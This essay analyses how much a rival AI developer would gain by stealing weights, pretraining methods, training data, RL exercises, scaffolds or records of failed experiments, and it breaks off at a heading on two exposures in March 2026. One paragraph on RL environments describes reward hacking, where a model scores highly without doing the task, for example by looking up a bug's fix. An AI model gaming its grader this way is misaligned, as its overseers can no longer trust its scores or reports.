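A weights file is a collection of large tables of numbers. An engineer can work out from the tables' sizes how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how many experts a mixture-of-experts design contains. The sizes don't show some details, such as how many experts the model uses for each token, but an engineer could find that number by trying different values until the model wrote sensible text.

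Banerjee thinks this is nearly all a thief would learn about methods. How much it helps depends on what the rival already knows. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the designs of very large models, so a competent developer would probably recognise most of what it found. An unusual design would be more valuable, since the rival would know that it had worked at full scale. But the file doesn't record the designs that the victim rejected.

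Banerjee mentions one exception. If a company had trained the model on its internal documents, a thief might be able to get trade secrets by asking the model for them. The weights would then contain some of the company's know-how as well as being a product of it. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping such documents out of the training data.

### What the file leaves out, and how it ages

RAND describes weights as the culmination of compute, data and algorithmic improvements. A rival that steals the weights still needs all three to build a successor, because the weights don't directly supply any of them.

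Even a developer with both its old weights and its old recipe has to redo most of the work when it builds a new model. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the South Korean company Upstage started its second large open model from its first, but could transfer only the core of the old weights that was compatible with the new design. It then trained the model on about 12 trillion tokens: 10 trillion of general material, 1 trillion of more strictly filtered material, and 0.9 trillion to help the model handle longer text. By comparison, the K2-Horizon team used 17 trillion tokens to train a model from scratch.

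Anthropic evidently believes that facts about its development process could help a rival even without its model weights. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at the company studying how far AI was speeding up its research. METR saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the performance of unreleased models. It reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Even without these redactions, the report would not have given readers any weights.

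A stolen model also stays the same while frontier models improve. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, the stolen model is behind by a factor of about 4 after six months and 15 after a year. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models at roughly twice its earlier pace. At double the pace, the stolen model would be behind by a factor of 15 after six months.

More training can keep a copy useful for longer, as Cursor showed by basing two successive products on the same weights. How long a copy stays useful depends just as much on the rival's own progress. DeepSeek, for example, is close enough to the frontier that it would soon have an equally good model of its own. A weaker developer would get more months of use from the same weights, but would have fewer chips and engineers to use them with.

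### When models do the research

Some writers expect weights to become far more valuable once models can do most AI research themselves. In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the agents of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, become good enough at coding to speed up its research dramatically. China, which is short of compute, steals the weights when it falls behind in software. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) places the theft in early 2027, when China is about six months behind, and expects it to narrow the gap significantly.

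The argument rests on four premises:

1. The stolen model can do a large share of AI research.
2. Faster research leads to better models sooner.
3. The thief has enough compute to run the model at a useful scale.
4. Without the theft, the thief would have waited a long time for an equally capable model.

If all four hold, a simple calculation gives the time saved. Let $r$ be the factor by which the stolen model speeds up the rival's progress, compared with the agents it already has, and let $D$ be the number of months before it would have built an equally good model itself. During those $D$ months, the rival makes as much progress as it would otherwise have made in $rD$ months. It is then ahead by $(r-1)D$ months of ordinary progress. Without the theft, the rival would by now have its own equally good agent, so it would make up that progress at the faster pace. The saving in calendar time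 is therefore

$$\Delta = \frac{(r-1)D}{r} = D\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)$$

| Speed-up $r$ | Months saved if $D$ is 6 | Months saved if $D$ is 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.7 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 14.4 |

The saving from this ranges from almost nothing, for a model that barely helps with research, to almost all of $D$, for one that does nearly all of it. The calculation supports the claim that weights become more valuable as research is automated, but the saving cannot exceed $D$, as with a stolen recipe.

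Models already do a good deal of AI research. The Rundown AI reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while people supervised, and the measure depends partly on Claude's own ratings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

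The agents' poor judgement is still grounds for scepticism, but less so than before. In interviews, OpenAI researchers complained about poor research taste and "AI slop", and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

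METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models improved on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. That would make $r$ about 1.7 if a rival got the same benefit. METR's estimate of 1.9 falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and the evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers.

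Work that agents can't do may limit how much they speed up research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time on such work, even instant coding could at most double their output, so $r$ couldn't exceed 2 and the theft couldn't save more than half of $D$. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

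How much stolen weights help a thief depends partly on how many copies of the model it can run. *AI 2027* makes this easy by assuming that China has gathered 10% of the world's AI compute in one place, about as much as a single leading American company has. Few real rivals have nearly that much, as the gap in spending between Anthropic and MiniMax suggests. More researchers also help less if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. A thief with a tenth of the victim's compute should therefore expect a much smaller $r$ than the victim measures, and splitting the chips between agents and experiments could reduce it further.

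**How long would the thief have waited?** Open models close to the frontier make $D$ short, which is Banerjee's main reason for doubting the value of released weights. Companies' best internal models are ahead of their public ones, so stealing an unreleased model gives a longer $D$. Dean adds that a lead in research speed can compound, because better agents help build better ones. The capability gap from a constant six-month lag then grows each year, and the lag itself could lengthen if the rival lacks the compute to keep up.

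With $r$ at 1.7 and $D$ at six months, a theft today would save about two and a half months. This estimate is generous for most rivals because it assumes they could use the model as intensively as Anthropic does and that their current agents give them no help. A developer could make a better estimate for its own models by measuring, before each release, how much faster its staff work with the new model than with the best one outsiders can get. It could then protect the weights more closely as that difference grows.

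## Pretraining methods

Nobody outside the leading companies can measure how much compute their secret pretraining methods save. Researchers have measured the savings from many public methods, and two of these, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, seem to account for most of the total.

### The transformer and the Chinchilla rule

The transformer replaced designs such as the LSTM, which keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at every token. A name mentioned a thousand tokens ago can affect the next prediction only if it has survived a thousand updates. In a transformer, each token can draw directly on every earlier one. For each token $i$ the model computes three lists of numbers: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the matches into shares that add up to 1, and uses those shares to average the values:

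$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} s_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of each query. In a sentence where "it" refers to a dog, most of the weight for "it" might go to "dog". Researchers call this step attention, and a team at Google published the design in 2017.

The Chinchilla rule is a way to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and the amount of training text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so doubling the model means halving the text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on bigger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow at about the same rate, and they trained a model called Chinchilla on that basis. Later work attributed the earlier mistake partly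 to the OpenAI team using small models and leaving some weights out when it measured their size.

Gundlach and colleagues turn both rules into formulas. With $10^{23}$ FLOP, the older formula recommends a model of about 220 billion weights trained on 75 billion tokens, and the newer one recommends about 15 billion weights and 1.1 trillion tokens. The smaller model predicts text better, and a developer could match the larger one with about a seventh of the compute. Putting other budgets into the formulas shows how much the saving depends on scale:

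| Compute used under the older rule (FLOP) | Factor by which the newer rule cuts it |
|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 1.0 |
| $10^{21}$ | 1.8 |
| $10^{22}$ | 3.4 |
| $10^{23}$ | 7.3 |
| $10^{24}$ | 18 |

The larger figures may be too high because they assume that developers would have followed the older formula at every scale, and for many models nobody knows what rule the developer used. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates a saving of only two- to fourfold for the frontier models of the time.

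### An older estimate of total progress

Ho and colleagues also estimated the combined effect of all pretraining improvements. They fitted a formula for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, to results from about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In the formula, loss falls as models and datasets grow, and the same model size and amount of data give a lower loss each year as methods improve. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 22,000.

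Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this approach assumes all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Some have better methods, and they choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well those methods work. If a developer can beat its competitors with a modest dataset and stops there, the historical record shows its model doing as well as others trained on far more text. Data therefore appears to matter little, and the formula attributes too much of the improvement over the years to better methods.

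The size of the error depends on $\beta$, which describes how quickly loss falls as data grows. The estimated rate of progress is a yearly improvement term divided by $\beta$, so a $\beta$ that is too small makes progress look too fast. Controlled experiments put $\beta$ at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill concludes that their estimate overstates the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. Dividing the growth rate by nine would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold.

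Whitfill warns that the two values of $\beta$ could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. The bias could also run the other way if the developers with the best methods had the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 93% or 16.5%, depending on the direction of the relationship between quality of methods and amount of data.

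One of the original paper's authors, writing for Epoch AI, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely, because different approaches suggest it. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks and got higher but broadly consistent estimates. But that approach also relies on historical records, and the ranges of the estimates he reviewed run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

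### Testing one change at a time

Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researchers decide which methods each model uses. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million weights. They replaced one part at a time with an older version, retuned the learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training), and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that level because every version could reach it. It is easy to reach, since a model at that loss typically gives the correct next token a probability of only about one in 200.

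The last column of this table converts each gain into time for a frontier developer that doesn't yet use the method and whose effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

| Newer method | What it changes | Gain | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | A formula applied inside each layer | 1.17 | 0.7 |
| Rotary encoding | How the model represents the order of tokens | 1.44 | 1.6 |
| AdamW | The optimiser, compared with plain gradient descent | 1.67 | 2.3 |
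| Normalising before each step | When the model rescales its internal numbers | 1.87 | 2.8 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of adjustments changes during training | Under 1.05 | About 0.2 or less |

Each of these changes gives less than a twofold gain, and combining them gives less than their separate gains imply. Four of them together have a measured gain of 1.33, which would save this developer 1.3 months, rather than the 5.6 months suggested by multiplying their separate gains. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs, while comparing individual runs gives a gain of 2.7.

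In small experiments, Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain over the LSTM of 7.9. Generous allowances for methods they didn't test, such as better datasets and better ways of dividing text into tokens, raised that figure to only about 76. The older estimate of 22,000 is still nearly 300 times larger.

### Gains that grow with compute

The team then tested whether the gains depend on scale. It trained modern transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights, transformers of the same sizes with four older parts, and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million weights. It tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

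$$\text{loss} = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The 1.9 is loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute $C$ grows. It was 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for the older-style ones and 0.067 for LSTMs. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the rest of the loss by about 19% for either kind of transformer and 14% for an LSTM.

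Because of this small difference, the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. In the fitted curves, the advantage grows about 2.4-fold each time the transformer's compute rises tenfold. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold. The newer parts of the transformer, by contrast, gave a nearly constant benefit at every size tested.

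Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to reconstruct the total gain at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithm of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by the older rule | 352 | 72% |
| From the older sizing rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

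The gains multiply, so their logarithms add, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the summed logarithms. If a developer's effective compute grows at a steady rate, the last column also shows each change's share of the time saved.

The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than the older estimate. Better data, methods the team left out, or errors in either estimate could explain the difference.

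### How reliable is the reconstruction?

The biggest weakness is extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used about $10^{17}$ FLOP, around five orders of magnitude less than the scale at which the team reports its total. An earlier version of the paper made a similar extrapolation, which Epoch AI called heroic, pointing out that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. If the curves aren't held fixed at a measured point, a 25% change in the difference between the exponents lowers the total to 17 or raises it to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain whether or not the curves are held fixed, so that finding is better supported than the total.

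The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tested one-layer and two-layer LSTMs and used the better version, but more tuning might have narrowed the gap.

On the other hand, the reconstruction may understate how much gains depend on scale. It gives mixture-of-experts designs a fixed 2-fold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that found larger gains, 7-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP in one and 20-fold at $10^{20}$ FLOP in the other. The estimates differ, but in both papers the gain increases with compute.

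An experiment with larger runs supports the finding that most newer changes save little compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models by published recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 recipe (GPT-2) to the 2025 recipe (OLMo-2) gave a 3.7-fold gain, well below the 12-fold gain from better data. A frontier developer still using the 2019 recipe would save about six months by adopting all the recipe changes made through 2025.

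This probably undervalues the newer recipes. Patel and Han argue that work on models helped mainly by making larger training runs possible. As models and chip clusters grow, training becomes unstable and memory runs out. Without methods that prevent these failures, a thief might be unable to complete a large run.

### What a thief would gain

If secret methods resemble published ones, most stolen methods would save a rival a few weeks or months, and a very few would save much more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a similar pattern inside the leading companies. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes him as writing that they regularly find improvements, often worth about 1.2-fold, sometimes about 2-fold and occasionally about 10-fold. At 15-fold annual growth, those gains would save about 3 weeks, 3 months and 10 months respectively.

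Adding up the months saved by each stolen trick would overstate the benefit. An analyst could get a better estimate by training one model with the recipient's current recipe and another with the complete stolen recipe, then comparing the two.

A thief with more compute gets more from a scale-dependent method. Someone training with $10^{19}$ FLOP would have saved nothing by stealing the Chinchilla rule before its publication, while someone training with $10^{23}$ could have saved most of the cost of the run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme version of this idea:

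$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of a developer's methods and $T$ is its training compute. A developer with $A = 20$ and $T = 10$ has a capability of 100, and doubling $A$ changes nothing, because the developer lacks the compute to use better methods. If $T$ is 40, the same improvement doubles capability from 800 to 1,600. Real methods needn't behave this sharply, but the example shows how a secret that is valuable to its owner could be useless to a small rival.

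Every serious developer already uses transformers and knows the Chinchilla rule, so stealing these two methods, the most valuable in the historical record, would no longer help a rival. To help, a stolen recipe would have to improve on published ones as recent as OLMo-2's.

This historical record may be a poor guide to current secrets, because companies have an incentive to withhold their best methods. In 2025 Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of model intelligence was falling about fourfold a year, while Patel and Han found a 1.24-fold annual fall from model recipes alone. Amodei's figure may include better data and more efficient use of chips, so it doesn't prove that the companies have undisclosed pretraining methods that produce large gains.

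### Can a few lines be worth $100 million?

Amodei also put a dollar value on some of these methods in a public interview in March 2025, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He warned of industrial espionage and said "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code".

A description of a valuable pretraining method can plausibly be very short. The attention formula fits on one line, and the Chinchilla rule describes how two numbers, model size and the amount of training data, should grow. Participants in a workshop for Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that an idea like attention could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A working implementation takes more than the idea, but a skilled developer could write one.

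The price depends on how much the user spends on training. A method with gain $k$ lets a developer get the same result for $1/k$ of the cost, so on spending $S$ it saves

$$S\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on final training runs in 2024. A method with a 1.25-fold gain would have saved $100 million if it applied to all of that spending. Rotary encoding and three other changes in the table of experiments had gains near or above 1.25. For MiniMax, which spent $32 million, even a tenfold gain would have saved only about $29 million.

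Amodei's claim is therefore believable for the largest companies, even without a discovery on the scale of the transformer. But a high price doesn't necessarily mean a long lead, since at 15-fold annual growth, a 1.25-fold gain saves about one month.

### Recognising a valuable method early

A company has to decide which methods to protect before it knows how useful they will be at full scale. Small experiments would have given a good early indication of the transformer's usefulness. Its advantage over the LSTM was already large in tiny models, and the difference in slope between their scaling curves suggested that it would grow. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, an Nvidia model from 2017. A developer could test a new method similarly by training models of several sizes and checking whether the gain increases with size.

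The same test would have failed for the Chinchilla rule. According to the formulas, its advantage over the older rule shrinks from about 1.5-fold at $10^{17}$ FLOP to almost nothing at $10^{19}$ before growing. A researcher who tried the rule at those sizes could reasonably have dropped it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake did little harm until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

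Scale-dependent methods become easier to notice as compute grows. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the transformer before 2026. A badly built transformer might then be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but its inventors could still hardly miss the improvement. This limits how much time a compute-rich rival can save by stealing a scale-dependent method, because the rival that would gain the most from the method would also be likely to discover it soonest.

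A rival with less compute than the victim might take years to discover the same pretraining method, and might not recognise its value even after stealing it. If the rival stole only the idea, it would have to pay for a large test or risk a full training run on it. The victim's results from large runs would remove much of that risk, so a company should guard those results as closely as the new method itself.

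## Data, post-training recipes and records of failure

Two developers can train the same architecture with the same compute and end up with very different models because they used different training text and post-training methods. The assets behind these differences include filters for web pages, automatically graded exercises and notes on failed experiments. A rival can buy some of these from suppliers, but many exist only inside the company that developed them.

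### Choosing and making training text

Most of the web is poor training material because it contains duplicates, spam and pages garbled during text extraction. Developers therefore run the text through a filter, a chain of programs that strips out menus and advertising, deletes near-duplicates and scores the remaining pages, often with a small model trained to recognise useful text. A thief would copy some code, the scoring model and the minimum score for keeping a page. These are expensive to reproduce because a developer can't judge a filter by inspecting it and has to train models on differently filtered text and compare the results.

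The developer must also decide how much web text, code, mathematics and other material to include. The final mix is just a list of percentages, but with six sources and steps of ten percentage points, there are 3,003 possible lists. Developers test a small sample of these on small models and estimate the rest. Someone who stole the final list could skip that search, although the best mix for one company's text may not suit another's.

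Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training. Davidson and colleagues describe a simple version for programming:

1. A model writes a puzzle and a solution.
2. A program runs the solution to see whether it works.
3. The developer discards the failures.
4. The model trains on the solutions that passed.

A thief could take the finished text, or the prompts and checking programs that produced it. The text would improve one or two models. The prompts and programs could also produce harder puzzles for later models. Most of the effort goes into keeping the puzzles varied and finding reliable ways to check answers. In subjects such as medicine and law, where a program often can't check the answer, AI companies pay experts to write questions and worked solutions. A rival can hire experts too, but it would have to find them, instruct them and check their work.

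### How much progress comes from better data?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data deserves much of the credit that usually goes to algorithms. Forecasters tend to attribute any AI progress that growth in compute doesn't explain to algorithms. Millidge thinks a large part of that remainder comes from a shift in training data from barely filtered web pages towards material written to teach particular skills.

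As evidence, he notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 models have almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but perform far better. He also cites Microsoft's Phi series, small models trained largely on synthetic text, as a sign of how much models can improve without growing. Finally, he points to spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of about $1 billion a year, mostly from leading AI developers as far as he could tell.

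None of this evidence isolates the effect of data quality. Qwen3's dataset was both bigger and better targeted than Llama 2's, so the comparison doesn't hold compute fixed. The spending shows that companies expect data to help, but not how much compute the data replaces. Millidge says he offers no detailed evidence.

Epoch AI took up the argument in 2026, partly because changes in architecture seemed too small to explain its own estimates of efficiency gains. A tenfold gain each year would compound to a million-fold over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have similar designs. Epoch considers synthetic data and distillation to be Millidge's strongest point. One early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of its teacher's training compute.

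Epoch still doubts that such savings are large enough to explain its estimates. Even a 40-fold saving would leave a factor of 25,000 unexplained, although several such savings might multiply. DistilBERT's saving also leaves out the compute used to train its teacher model. Some studies found very fast progress even though they tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. Epoch concludes that better data and scale-dependent methods both matter, but that neither fully explains its estimates. Models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which favours the data explanation.

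Better data is also a poor explanation for the older estimate of a 22,000-fold gain. The estimate was based on how well models predict text, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that better data mainly improves benchmark scores and practical usefulness.

As a direct test, Millidge proposed training an old and a new model recipe on both old and new data, with compute held fixed. The experiment that found a 12-fold gain from data by 2025 and a 3.7-fold gain from model recipes was a small version of this test, and its results support his view. But careful filtering may matter less for frontier models, which have more capacity to learn from mediocre text.

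A rough calculation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also gives data a large role. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a public training program called nanochat matched its performance for $73. The essay splits this 600-fold fall in cost as follows:

| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5 |
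| Better data | 8 |

GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nanochat from carefully selected educational pages. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 45% of the improvement that hardware doesn't explain. The factors behind this figure are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that data plausibly played a large role.

For a developer whose effective compute grows 15-fold a year, 8-fold and 12-fold gains would save about 9 and 11 months. A rival would save that much only if it still used text from 2019, because anyone can now download far better collections. The benefit of a theft therefore depends on how much better the victim's private data is than the best data the rival already has. Nobody outside the leading companies has measured that difference.

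The benefit would also be uneven. A rival that stole a company's mathematics exercises would probably see its model improve more at mathematics than at other subjects. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a pupil drilled for an exam by its parents, and suspects that Llama 2 contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008 than Qwen3 does.

### Exercises with automatic grading

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use exercises for reinforcement learning, for an FAQ that Epoch AI published in January 2026. They define an environment as the actions a model can take and the setting in which it takes them, such as a file system or a copy of a website. A task adds an instruction and a grader, which scores each attempt. In a copy of Airbnb, the instruction might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and the grader would check the answer.

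A rival can buy many of these exercises. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts the price of a website replica at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Individual tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000, so a library of 10,000 would cost $2 million to $20 million. A rival that stole the library would still have to pay for the compute to train on it, which would cost more than the tasks themselves. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 of compute per task, which comes to $24 million for the library.

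Suppliers charge four to five times as much for exclusive use. The premium may only replace the sales that the supplier gives up, so it may not show that developers will pay a lot to keep good exercises from competitors.

Good exercises are harder to get than you would expect from their prices. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up the solution or find a later version of the code that already contains the fix. The people who build the exercises have to find and close such loopholes over many rounds of testing. Several interviewees also found it hard to recruit supervisors, motivate contractors and maintain quality as the number of exercises grew. A thief would therefore gain most from exercises that have already been tested and fixed.

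Exercises also have to suit the model. Many training methods make several attempts at a task and reinforce the ones that score above average. In the simplest version, attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the signal

$$a_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, all the signals are zero and the model learns nothing. Interviewees wanted models to succeed at least 2 to 3% of the time. At a success rate of 2%, a set of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success. At 0.1%, the chance is only 6%. A rival with a weaker model might therefore find many of a leading company's exercises too hard to learn from, at least at first, while a rival with an equally strong model could use them immediately.

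**Reward design.** For a programming task, the reward could simply be 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. But bad code can pass tests, so a designer might use a formula such as

$$R = T + aQ - bL$$

Here $T$ is the test result, $Q$ is another model's rating of the code's quality, $L$ is the length of the answer, and $a$ and $b$ set how much $Q$ and $L$ matter. If $a$ is too large, the model may learn to get high ratings with code that doesn't work. If $b$ is too large, the model may leave out parts that users need. The formula and the instructions for the rater might fit on a page, but the designer may have needed several long training runs to get them right. A rival that stole the page would avoid many of those runs, provided its own model didn't find different loopholes.

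**Agent scaffolding.** A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it work as an agent. It describes the tools to the model, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. It also selects what to keep when a session gets too long, and it may divide a large job among several copies of the model. A competent engineer can write a basic scaffold, but a good one reflects many small corrections made after watching agents fail at real work. Scaffolds are harder to keep secret than training methods, because part of the software may run on customers' computers. But a stolen scaffold may work less well with the thief's model, which wasn't trained to use it. Cursor, for example, trained its coding model in imitations of Cursor's editor.

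### How much post-training methods have gained

In the widest survey of gains from these methods, from 2023, Davidson and colleagues found that most of the methods they studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use one of these methods usually cost less than 1% as much as its original training.

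| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off training cost | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% of original training | Unchanged |
| Teaching a model to use a web browser | Over 13 on one question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
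| An agent scaffold called LATS | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

A fivefold gain equals about seven months of growth at 15-fold a year. These methods may be less valuable to a thief than that suggests, because each gain applies to particular tests, and Davidson and colleagues didn't know how large the gains would be in combination. They also left out the cost of developers' time. All the methods in the table are now public.

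Post-training has since become much more expensive. According to *RL Environments*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that Meta spent less than $1 million on post-training its first LLaMA model in 2023, $10 million to $20 million on Llama 2, and more than $50 million on Llama 3.1, which had a post-training team of about 200 people. The same page cites an Epoch AI estimate of $6.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for the first reinforcement-learning phase of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which is about 15% of the $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for all of the model's training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

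These are isolated figures. Companies publish so little about their post-training compute that Epoch can't estimate how quickly the methods are improving. Anthropic has informally put the rate at threefold a year, without explaining the figure. Epoch also lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained roughly tenfold on difficult science and mathematics tests. That would be worth about ten months at 15-fold annual growth. However, several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, so stealing the method on its release day would have saved them only those months.

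A company could stay ahead for longer if nobody can infer its post-training methods from its products. Its rewards, filters and order of training stages are more likely to stay hidden than the general idea of a reasoning model, which became obvious as soon as OpenAI released one.

### What a list of failures is worth

A record of a failed experiment can save a competitor from repeating it. The law firm Jones Day (2025) explains that American law once required a trade secret to be in use, which excluded failures. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act of 1979 changed this, and its official commentary says that expensive research proving a process won't work can be a trade secret. When Waymo sued Uber in 2017 over self-driving technology, it accused a former employee of taking secrets that included its knowledge of "dead-end" designs.

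Suppose a rival has ten ideas for improving its training, of which two would work. It can't tell which, so it tests them one at a time in random order and stops at the first success. With $N$ ideas of which $K$ work, the average number of tests is

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

If two of ten ideas work and a rival tests them one at a time in random order, it needs an average of 11/3, or about 3.7, tests to find one that works. If the rival steals a list of the eight failures, it needs only one test. At $5 million and one month per test, the list saves about $13 million and 2.7 months on average.

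The saving depends on how the rival searches:

| Rival's approach | Average tests without the list | Tests with the list | Money saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, until one idea works | 3.7 | 1 | $13 million | 2.7 months |
| One at a time, until both have worked | 7.3 | 2 | $27 million | 5.3 months |
| All at once | 10 | 2 | $40 million | None |

A rival with enough compute to test every idea at once saves the most money from the theft but no time, while a rival that has to test ideas one after another gets a head start.

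In the first case, each known failure saves only a third of a test on average, because the rival had a one-in-three chance of trying that idea before finding one that worked. Giri, Pastor and Freed similarly note in *Trade Secret Valuation in IP Disputes* (2023) that a defendant in a lawsuit might never have tried some of the owner's failed approaches, especially if it was already experienced. If the rival in the example had already ruled out five of the eight failures, it would need two tests on average without the list, and the list would save just one of them.

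Giri and colleagues add that old failures may no longer matter, and that a company may reveal its dead ends by releasing a product that uses a different approach. They also distinguish independent attempts from attempts that build on one another. Without a record of attempts that build on one another, a rival would probably repeat more of the same mistakes, so having that record would save it more work.

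The most valuable records of failure are probably those of ideas that failed only in large experiments. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A rival could test such an idea in a small experiment, get an encouraging result and then waste a large run on it. Records of failures in small experiments would be less reliable, since some of those ideas might have worked at scale.

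A rival can't easily learn about failures from published research. *Rewarding Failure*, by Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki, argues that companies disclose too few negative results because they have no easy way to profit from them. Stolen records may also be incomplete because, according to Jones Day, companies don't always document failures as well as successes. Training programs log each run automatically, but a log may not explain why the staff abandoned an idea.

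### Two exposures in March 2026

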